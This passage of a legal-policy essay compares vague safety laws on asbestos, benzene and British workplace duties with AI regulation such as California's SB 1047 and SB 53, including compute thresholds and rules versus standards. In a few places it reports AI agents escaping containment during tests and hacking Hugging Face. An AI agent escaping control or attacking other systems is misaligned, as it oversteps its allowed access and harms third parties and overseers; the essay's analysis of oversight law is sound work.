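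In 2016, Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs. The agency still has to consider costs when it chooses a restriction. In 2024, it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies were still importing, though it gave some of them up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups have challenged that ban in court as well.

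Congress kept the phrase "unreasonable risk", which is as vague as it was in 1976. It evidently thought the bigger problem was how many alternatives the EPA had to rule out.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

The evidence was much less certain for benzene, a solvent also found in petrol. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires standards for toxic substances that ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers "material impairment of health". In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA knew that high exposures caused leukaemia, but had little direct evidence about exposures around 10 parts per million. It assumed that no level was safe and set the limit at the lowest level it thought the industry could achieve.

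The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" meant but did not set a number. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer by drinking chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act on it. He also said that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in his dissent that scientists sometimes cannot measure a risk, and that the ruling would make workers bear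 the danger until scientists could.

OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987, it restored the limit that the Court had struck down. The agency had been able to prove a significant risk, but doing so had taken years. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

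OSHA could manage this for one chemical but not for hundreds, so in 1989 it tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. Another appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Most of OSHA's exposure limits still date from 1971.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes one of the vaguest duties of all. Every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have a similar duty to other people their business might put at risk, and breaching either duty is a crime.

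The phrase is older than the act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The employer can leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test favours safety, but it doesn't specify exactly which precautions an employer must take.

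Section 40 of the act makes the duty much easier to enforce. Once the prosecution has shown that the employer did not ensure someone's safety, the employer must prove on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* (2002) that this burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run a business that creates risks and are well placed to know what precautions they could have taken.

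*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how little the prosecution may have to prove. Shaun Riley died on a farm when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load. The defendants, two companies and a director, argued that the prosecution had to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed and held that Riley's death at work was enough to show that his employer had not ensured his safety. The defendants therefore had to prove that they had done all that was reasonably practicable.

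Lord Hope added two limits. The act covers only material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones, and if nobody has been hurt, prosecutors may have to do more than assert that a risk existed.

Prosecutors can still win a safety case when harm is hard to prove. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found that the museum had not properly maintained a rooftop cooling system, where the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease could grow. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that people in the street could actually have inhaled the bacteria. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 forbids exposing people to a risk, and a risk means only the possibility of danger.

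The European Commission thought the British duty was too lenient. It argued that EU law made employers responsible for any harm to their workers' health, with only narrow exceptions, so Britain should remove the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission had the burden of proof, and in 2007 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved that EU law required liability without fault, or that the British wording gave workers too little protection.

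In recent years, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace safety regulator, has completed roughly 200 to 350 prosecutions a year and won convictions in more than 90% of them. That rate doesn't show how many employers who break the law are convicted, because the regulator chooses which cases to bring, many follow an injury, and many defendants plead guilty. Deaths at work have fallen from about 650 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year, but Britain has also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry.

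### Why some vague laws worked

| Law | Who had to prove what | Had anyone been harmed? | Guidance on what was enough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car standards (*Chrysler*) | NHTSA: that its test was objective | Yes, in crashes generally | A test, but with a loosely specified dummy | Test struck down |
| US car recalls ("Wheels") | Government: a significant number of failures. GM: gross abuse by owners | Wheels had broken | GM's own load limits, which the two sides disputed | Rule favourable to the government |
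| US car recalls (X-cars) | Government: that the brakes had caused the skids | Cars had skidded | No accepted measure of when wheels lock too early | Government lost |
| US chemicals (asbestos) | EPA: that no milder measure would do | Yes, on a large scale | None on how much analysis was enough | Most of the ban overturned |
| US workplaces (benzene) | OSHA: a significant risk at the old limit | Yes, at high exposures | None until the Court gave examples | Limit struck down, restored nine years after OSHA first set it |
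| British workplaces | Prosecution: exposure to a risk. Employer: that it could not reasonably have done more | Often | Official codes of practice and decades of cases | Conviction in most prosecutions |

The wording of these laws does not explain the results. "Reasonably practicable" is no more precise than "unreasonable risk", and "defect" was barely defined.

The burden of proof explains more of these outcomes. Under "Wheels" and in Britain, the government has to prove something fairly visible, such as a broken part or an exposed worker, and the company then has to justify itself. In the asbestos and benzene cases, the agency had to prove everything, including what would happen under a different rule. The X-car case fits this pattern because the court left the government to prove that the brakes were at fault.

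Past harm makes a case easier for a government to win, but it is neither required nor always enough. The Science Museum's conviction did not depend on anyone falling ill, and the EPA lost a case about a substance that had killed thousands of people.

Guidance helps both regulators and those they regulate. British regulators publish approved codes of practice, and under the 1974 act an employer that has ignored a relevant code must show that it met its duty in some other way. An employer that has followed the code can defend itself well against most accusations. The manufacturers in *Chrysler* had no comparable protection, because their test results could differ from the government's even when they followed the specification.

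Other differences between these cases may matter as much. The airbag, asbestos and benzene cases were about rules for whole industries, which American judges examined closely because of the rules' cost, while each British prosecution was about one employer's past conduct. A British regulator that tried to ban a material outright might face more of the problems the EPA did.

### Should AI developers have to prove that they did enough?

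A legislature could copy the British duty by requiring a developer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its models do not put the public at risk. The developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In a case like the Hugging Face hack, the state would show that agents had escaped and attacked another company. OpenAI would then have to explain why it had not cut the agents off from the internet or kept people ready to stop them.

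At present, California has to extract evidence from OpenAI, which gains little by volunteering it. A company that had to prove its own precautions would have a reason to keep logs, staffing records and discussions of safer options, and would want to show them to the judge.

The duty would be less extreme than the eight states' proposed order against OpenAI, which would require proof that self-improving models are aligned. Under the British rule, a company has to prove only that any further precaution would have been grossly disproportionate, not that its product is safe.

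However, reversing the burden of proof would not help a judge determine how large a risk is. In the earlier example, two experts disagreed about the risk of an attack that might kill 10,000 people. A $200 million delay was clearly worthwhile on the state's estimate, but on the developer's it would cost 2,000 times as much as the expected harm. With the burden reversed, a judge who could not choose between the estimates would have to rule for the state instead of the developer.

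Developers could fairly object that they would lose in court whenever the science was unsettled. A British builder can consult a code of practice on scaffolding that draws on decades of experience, but nobody has that much experience with containing AI agents. Almost any precaution also seems justified when the risk is extinction, so the duty could become a ban that no legislature had voted for.

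I think the case for reversing the burden is good when an agent has already escaped or a company has skipped a precaution that its competitors take. It is much weaker when the state relies entirely on a forecast. Lord Hope's second limit is similar, since it requires more from prosecutors when nobody has been hurt.

American law leaves room for such a clause, especially if the penalties are civil. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed states to make even criminal defendants prove some defences, as long as the prosecution proves every element of the crime.

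### AI has no failure statistics

The "Wheels" method depends on counting failures. This was possible because the wheels were all of the same type, GM knew roughly how many it had sold, and everyone could recognise a broken one. These conditions don't exist for frontier AI.

OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times is hard to assess because the state has not published the number of test runs. The failure rate would be about 8% if there were 1,000 runs and about 0.0008% if there were 10 million. The D.C. Circuit told judges to consider the failure rates of comparable parts, but AI developers have no shared definition of a loss of control, so a judge could not tell whether OpenAI's rate was high.

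AI companies also replace their models so often that failures of an earlier version may be weak evidence of how the current one behaves. An AI company could make this argument more easily than GM, whose trucks stayed the same for years after it sold them.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers has plainly failed, whatever the reason, much like a car wheel that breaks. A chatbot whose user commits a crime is more like a car that skids, because the cause may be the chatbot, the user or both. NHTSA faced similar uncertainty about the cause when Ford transmissions slipped from park into reverse. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency claimed to have more than 23,000 reports but settled without a recall, partly because the drivers' own actions might have contributed and a defect would have been so hard to prove.

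Publicity may also inflate the number of reports. The Hugging Face hack could have prompted more reports of escapes, just as the film prompted more complaints about X-cars.

This comparison barely applies to catastrophic risk. OSHA could estimate the danger of low benzene exposures because it had counted leukaemia deaths among workers who breathed much more of it, and it assumed that the risk fell roughly in line with the dose. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between an AI agent that escapes a test and one that kills thousands of people.

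## Should a legislature write a precise rule or a general standard?

A legislature can decide how much of a safety duty to define in advance even if it cannot measure the risk from an AI model. It can write a rule that lists the tests developers must run, or a standard that requires them to take reasonable care and leaves a court to decide, perhaps years later, which tests that required. California tried several versions of a standard in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then mostly avoided the choice in SB 53.

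### When is a rule worth writing?

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between a rule and a standard mainly as a question of cost. He pointed out that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer before anybody acts. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to pay for advice on what the standard requires of it, and a court has to decide again in each case.

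Writing a precise rule takes a legislature more work up front, but it saves people from having to work out what a general standard requires each time they apply it. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Millions of drivers need to know how fast they may go, so a speed limit saves a great deal of argument. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which counts against writing detailed rules for them.

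Suppose it costs $5 million to research and write a rule on how to isolate AI agents during hacking tests. Under a standard that requires "adequate" isolation, a developer would spend an extra $200,000 on advice each time it had to decide what was adequate, so the rule would pay for itself after 25 decisions. If five developers each made four such decisions a year, the standard would cost them $4 million a year. A rule that went out of date after one year would then cost $1 million more than the standard, but one that lasted two years would cost $3 million less.

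The answer therefore depends heavily on how long a rule stays useful. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is easy to write and doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new kind of model, so it makes sense as a rule even if it applies to only five companies. A list of approved biology tests, however, might be obsolete within months. The answer also depends on litigation, because a single dispute over the word "adequate" could cost more than the $1 million the standard saves in the first year.

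Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires. Knowing in advance matters more for AI disasters than for most accidents, because a court ruling on what a developer should have done to prevent a mass-casualty attack comes too late to help the victims.

He distinguished between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. A rule can have many conditions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. People often complain that rules cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, but that may only mean that a particular rule is too simple. SB 53's computing threshold, a very simple rule, would apply equally to a large harmless model and a large dangerous one. A rule that also depended on test results would fit the danger better, though it would cost more to write and check.

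### Does uncertainty make companies more careful or less?

Companies often complain that vague laws force them to be too careful, while campaigners worry that such laws let companies do too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that either can happen, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) developed the idea.

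Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of care. It doesn't know exactly how much care a court will require, but it knows that more care makes a penalty less likely. The table shows the cost of care plus the expected penalty, in millions of dollars.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of liability | Total if the penalty is 10 | Total if the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 60% | 7 | 1.6 |
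| Medium | 2 | 30% | 5 | 2.3 |
| High | 3 | 5% | 3.5 | 3.05 |

Under the same vague standard, the developer saves money by taking the most care if the penalty is 10 and by taking the least if it is 1.

Uncertainty gives a developer less reason to take care, because a careless developer might escape liability. But each extra precaution also reduces the developer's chance of having to pay, which gives it more reason to take care, and this second effect grows with the size of the penalty. Calfee and Craswell found that companies may take too much care even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

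They also worked out the best size for a fixed penalty, K:

K = L′(x) ÷ F′(x)

Here x is the level of risk in the conduct that is best for society. L′(x) is the extra harm expected if the conduct is slightly riskier, and F′(x) is the extra chance of liability. In the table, moving from low to medium care costs 1 and cuts the chance of liability by 30 percentage points. If the move prevents just enough harm to be worth its cost, the penalty should be 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

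The developer chooses low care if the penalty is below 3.3, medium care if it is between 3.3 and 4, and high care if it is above 4. A legislature that wants medium care therefore has to set the penalty quite accurately. With a precise rule that required medium care, any penalty above 1 would be enough if the state caught every violation, and the developer would have no reason to take more care than that. But the legislature would have to know that medium care was the right level.

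SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks very low on this analysis. Serious safeguards for a frontier model could easily cost ten times the amounts in the table, or $10 million, $20 million and $30 million. With a $1 million penalty and the same chances of liability, the totals would be $10.6 million, $20.3 million and $30.05 million, so the developer would take the least care. A precise rule would not fix this, because paying the penalty would still be cheaper than spending another $10 million on safety. Concern for its reputation might persuade the developer to spend the money anyway.

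Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov found that more legal uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law, according to a summary of their paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017). They think this explains why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones. OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a more exact definition of a serious incident fits that pattern, although the company also had reason to look cooperative because its agents had hacked Hugging Face a month earlier.

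*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. It also finds that legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A vague AI law might therefore make developers cautious at first, then lose its effect as lawyers learned how much developers could leave undone without much legal risk.

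### How the wording of SB 1047 changed

The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one.

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of these harms, and the harm would be much harder to cause without it:

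- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

Under the bill, a developer that could not exclude the possibility had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer that could exclude the possibility was exempt from most of the bill's safety duties.

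Ruling out a possibility is very hard in this field. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a model may pass only because its testers were unskilled. Before training, there is no model to test. Under the draft, developers also had to allow for changes that other people might make later, and for abilities that would appear only after experts had modified the model.

The bill softened this in two ways. A developer could exempt a model if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than an existing model that obviously lacked hazardous capabilities, and was no more capable in general. A developer that mistakenly exempted a model in good faith was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

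By June, the California Legislature had changed the test to "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. It added that this phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but did not say how much confidence was enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase and have decades of practice that give it meaning, but AI developers had almost none.

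Legislators made the bill's coverage more precise at the same time. The April draft included any model that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In June, they deleted that clause and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. An accountant can check a cost much more easily than a judge can compare a new model with a hypothetical one from 2024.

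In August, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The bill now required a developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This shifted the test from what a developer could establish about its model to how the developer had behaved. A court would find behavior easier to judge, because it could look at meetings, test results and competitors' precautions. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

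From April onwards, SB 1047 also required the safety protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed them. Third parties had to be able to repeat the tests as well. SB 53 requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each subject. Under SB 1047's wording, OpenAI could hardly have defended itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework ambiguous, since the ambiguity might also have been a violation.

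### Penalties only after harm

The August amendments also removed most of the penalties that the state could seek before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could seek the main penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The state could still seek an injunction earlier.

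This was close to what Anthropic had requested in a July 2024 letter to Wiener. The company argued that safety practice was too new for the state to know which precautions worked, and that officials might force developers to adopt useless ones. It wanted courts to judge a developer's protocol mainly after a catastrophe, with earlier enforcement only for obvious failures such as having no protocol or lying about it.

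Anthropic's argument about knowledge is a good one, and it fits Kaplow's analysis. It would also have saved courts from having to price a danger on which experts disagreed. But waiting for harm makes a penalty much weaker. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing for a model, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $100 million. In the earlier example with safeguards costing $10 million to $30 million, a penalty that large would make high care the cheapest choice. If a violation has only a 1% chance of causing harm, however, the expected penalty falls to a hundredth of that, and the cheapest choice is low care again. (This assumes that extra care does not change the 1%.)

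Having to pay damages to victims would give the developer another reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the worst disasters the bill was meant to prevent. A firm that would go bankrupt after causing $50 billion of damage has no more financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion of damage than to avoid causing $50 billion.

In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He said the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous.

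### The industry's objections and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill. It told Wiener that Congress should regulate the national security risks of frontier models, and that a California law could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Meta and other supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, objected that a developer could be liable for what other people did with a model after changing it. Start-ups feared that they would not know how to comply. Eight of California's members of Congress said that the science of testing was still at an early stage and that much of the guidance developers would need did not exist yet.

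Wiener and the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill replied that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt, which excluded almost all start-ups. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control. Moving to another state would not exempt a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. They also said that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for severe risks, and that people could already sue them for negligence.

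The last reply is a strong answer to the claim that "reasonable care" would be an unprecedented burden, since negligence law already imposes it. It does less to show that the standard was clear, because courts would have had the bill's list of factors to consider but no guidance on how much care was enough. The objection about open models was harder to answer, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published, and its only effective precaution may be not to publish them.

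Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models because they were large and expensive, even when they performed basic tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the law to consider whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, and to rest on evidence of what AI systems could do.

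His message did not complain that "reasonable care" was too vague. He objected to the bill's most precise provision, the threshold of computing and cost, because it was a poor measure of danger. This is the usual complaint about simple rules. (SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold.)

### Why SB 53 relied on disclosure

The working group Newsom convened published its final report in June 2025. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, reports of serious incidents and third-party checks, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener rewrote SB 53, originally a narrower bill, based on these recommendations.

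Disclosure had political advantages. Newsom was unlikely to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. Disclosure also let legislators act without deciding which safeguards were good enough. Each developer would write its own framework, and the state would learn what developers did and what went wrong from the frameworks and incident reports. Legislators could later use that information to write better rules.

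Along with the open-ended duty of reasonable care, the legislature dropped SB 1047's requirement for a protocol that outsiders could check. That requirement didn't depend on how much risk was acceptable, so legislators could have kept it without restoring the duty. Companies would have objected that precise promises attract lawsuits, and some might have promised less as a result. Legislators could have limited this by setting a minimum list of subjects on which every framework had to contain a checkable promise.

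### What each approach does better

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules. Rules give companies more certainty about what to do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances.

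A standard is hard to evade because it covers dangers that nobody listed. SB 53's list of reportable incidents, for example, failed to cover the Hugging Face hack about seven months after the law took effect. A developer under a general duty to contain its agents could not have argued that this kind of escape was missing from a list, or defended an outdated test just because a statute still named it.

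Courts may be too slow to make a standard useful, though. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems and so has an interest in the matter, argues that judges and juries without technical expertise decide what reasonable care required only after someone has been injured. By then, the field may have changed so much that developers can learn little from the ruling. A juror might have to judge which tests a company should have chosen ten years earlier. This objection is stronger for technical choices than for basic ones. A ruling that a company should not have left its alerts unattended during a dangerous test would still be useful ten years later.

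A precise rule tells developers from the start what the law requires. If the rule were to disconnect agents from the internet during hacking tests, the state could prove a violation from network records. The state would need few experts, and could bring several such cases for the cost of one dispute about reasonable care. Smaller developers would also benefit, because they would not need a large legal department to interpret the law. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary, raises this problem of interpretation with terms such as "unreasonable risk", and doubts that state governments have enough expertise to enforce them consistently.

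The same commentary also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. This is mainly a danger of precise rules, because a legislature can specify a document much more easily than it can specify safety. For example, a developer could obey a rule requiring it to disconnect an agent from the internet, but the agent might still escape through another system on the company's network.

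A legislature can reduce both problems by using a rule and a standard together. It could require developers to disconnect agents during hacking tests and to take reasonable care to contain them. The state could prove most violations with network records, and would need the standard only for an escape that the legislature had not anticipated. The legislature would have to say explicitly that obeying the rule is not a complete defence, or developers would argue that it had already decided how much containment was enough. Developers would then be less certain of what the law requires, but they would still know the minimum.

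### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with principles and probably move towards rules as safety practice matures. An early principle might require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Some duties could be rules from the start, such as a duty to report specific kinds of information. Duties to prevent misuse should stay general for longer, because the best techniques keep changing. Training a model to refuse harmful requests was the usual method for several years, but newer research suggested that altering the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better.

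Schuett and colleagues do not think principles are enough on their own. They argue that regulators should have powers to investigate and correct bad practices, and might need staff based permanently in developers' offices. Before deploying a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The regulator would need experts to assess these cases, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up that expertise urgently.

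Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
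- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about the law.

The last is plausible for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, but less so for one just above SB 53's threshold. Schuett and colleagues concede that the fourth could support either approach. Companies that put profit before safety might interpret a principle as weakly as possible, but they might also look for ways around a rule.

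The sixth assumption is the most doubtful in the United States. An expert regulator could plausibly assess a safety case more easily than it could write one. Under the state laws, however, an attorney general has to persuade a judge who may never have seen a safety case and will hear only what the two sides choose to present. A principle that a regulator could apply after a few months of discussion could take years to enforce in court. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-based approach might be better if governments reject one of their assumptions. They accept that it might also be better if three conditions all hold: adequate safety measures already exist, people outside the companies can develop new ones equally well, and legal certainty is a major goal.

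Regulation does not always start with general standards and move to precise rules. Nuclear regulation in the United States began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts, and later became more flexible. The government had more nuclear expertise when that regulation began than any state now has in AI, so it was better placed to start with rules.

Someone also has to replace the principles with rules. Developers that already satisfy a vague principle at low cost will say that industry practices are not mature enough for rules, and they know more about those practices than legislators do. A statute could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for an agency to either propose specific requirements or explain publicly why it cannot. SB 53 requires annual recommendations about its definitions, but it gives no agency the power to write safety requirements for developers.

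## Which AI safety duties can be written as tests?

Courts can most easily apply a specific safety duty if it is testable, meaning that a stated procedure can establish a breach and any competent person who followed it would get the same result. The Sixth Circuit required much the same of an "objective" crash test in *Chrysler*. The table ranks eight kinds of duty from easiest to hardest to test.

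| Duty | What someone would check | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Two dates | When the period began |
| Publication | Whether the document was online that day | Whether it said enough |
| Record-keeping | Whether the records exist and cover the whole period | Whether anyone altered them |
| Staffing and logging | Rotas, and the time between each alert and the response | Whether the person on duty was competent |
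| Compute thresholds | How many chips ran, for how long and how hard | Which computing counts |
| Security controls | Whether each listed control works when someone tries to get past it | Whether the list was long enough |
| Capability limits | A model's score on a fixed test | Almost every choice in the test |
| Proof that a model is safe | No agreed procedure exists | What "safe" means and how much evidence is enough |

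Technical complexity has little to do with this order. A log of every alert during a hacking test is very technical, but anyone can calculate the time between two entries. California says that one of OpenAI's training runs continued for two hours after the company detected an escape in September. If the law had required someone to stop the run within 15 minutes, the log would show whether OpenAI had complied. Without such a rule, the state has to persuade a judge that two hours was too long.

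One part of a duty can be easy to test while another is hard. The Massachusetts Senate's version of a bill still under negotiation in August 2026 would require an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. A court could easily check whether a developer met the deadline, but the developer could meet it with a very shallow evaluation.

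Security duties can be only partly written as tests, because a legislature can list precautions but not every way of getting around them. A judge can find out whether two people had to approve each copy of a model's weights. But if the law required the weights to be "secure", an expert's failure to steal them wouldn't prove that they were, because someone else might succeed.

### What counts towards a compute threshold

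SB 53's threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations, but the act does not say how to estimate the number or how accurate the estimate must be. The European Commission (2025) does both in its guidelines on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. One of its methods multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their top speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

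Suppose a developer ran 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold. At 25%, the total would be about 9.6 × 10^25, just below it. The developer's records should show the average speed, but an outsider who knew only how many chips the company had rented could not tell whether the law applied.

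The other method starts from the model's design. For some large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods' results to check a developer's declaration. A cloud provider might also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets.

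Deciding which operations to count is harder. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It does not mention two other common uses of computing. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by other models, and they use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

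A hypothetical student model has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its developer spends 1.5 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. Training the teacher model took 3 × 10^26 operations.

| What the law counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run only | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 8.7 × 10^25 | No |
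| Also generating private synthetic data | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Also training the teacher | 4.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second row follows SB 53's express list. In court, the state could argue that generating the data was part of the original training run, and the developer could reply that it was only preparation. The third row follows the Commission's guidelines, which count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data, safety tests, and the training of reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning) and teacher models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes strict limits on advanced AI, would also count the teacher's training.

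The Commission admits it cannot write an exhaustive list because training methods change too fast. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so even this numerical threshold depends on a standard.

Another dispute is whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the computing someone else used to train it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks what would happen if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. If Alibaba's computing counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used, so neither Airbnb nor the state would know.

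The act's wording gives Airbnb a good argument that it isn't covered. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, which suggests that only the computing a company does itself counts. But this reading adds to Curl's opposite worry, that a company could fine-tune a powerful open model, sell a product close to the frontier, and have no duties under SB 53. Curl would count all the computing but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, though lawyers could still dispute what "substantial" means.

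Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe ways a developer could deliberately stay under a compute threshold. They estimate that reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can cut the computing needed by up to a factor of ten. A developer can also use less computing in training and more each time the model answers. They found that fine-tuning makes a significant difference to a language model's performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much computing as the original training. They therefore suggested that the United States count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% as much. Developers would then not have to record every small adjustment, but they would have a reason to stay just below 15%. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all fine-tuning.

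Even a perfect count of training compute would be only a rough guide to a model's danger. The research institute Epoch AI, writing with staff of Google DeepMind, notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also train models to reason through problems, which improves them far more per computing operation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a difficult science test, while o1, a reasoning model probably built on it, scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as the first stage. Tools such as web search also make a model more capable without any further training.

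A legislature therefore has to choose between a threshold that tracks capability well and one that outsiders can check. Counting more uses of computing makes the threshold a better measure of capability, but someone then has to find and interpret more records. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify, all of which favour counting fewer uses.

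A short list of models chosen by a compute threshold is good enough if it decides only which companies have to publish documents or report incidents. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The developer of a harmless model on that list would have some extra paperwork, but a ban based on the same threshold could stop a harmless model and allow a dangerous one. A statute could also say who has the burden of proof near the threshold. For example, it could cover any model whose estimated compute is less than 30% below the threshold unless the developer proves that the true figure is below it.

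### One model, many scores

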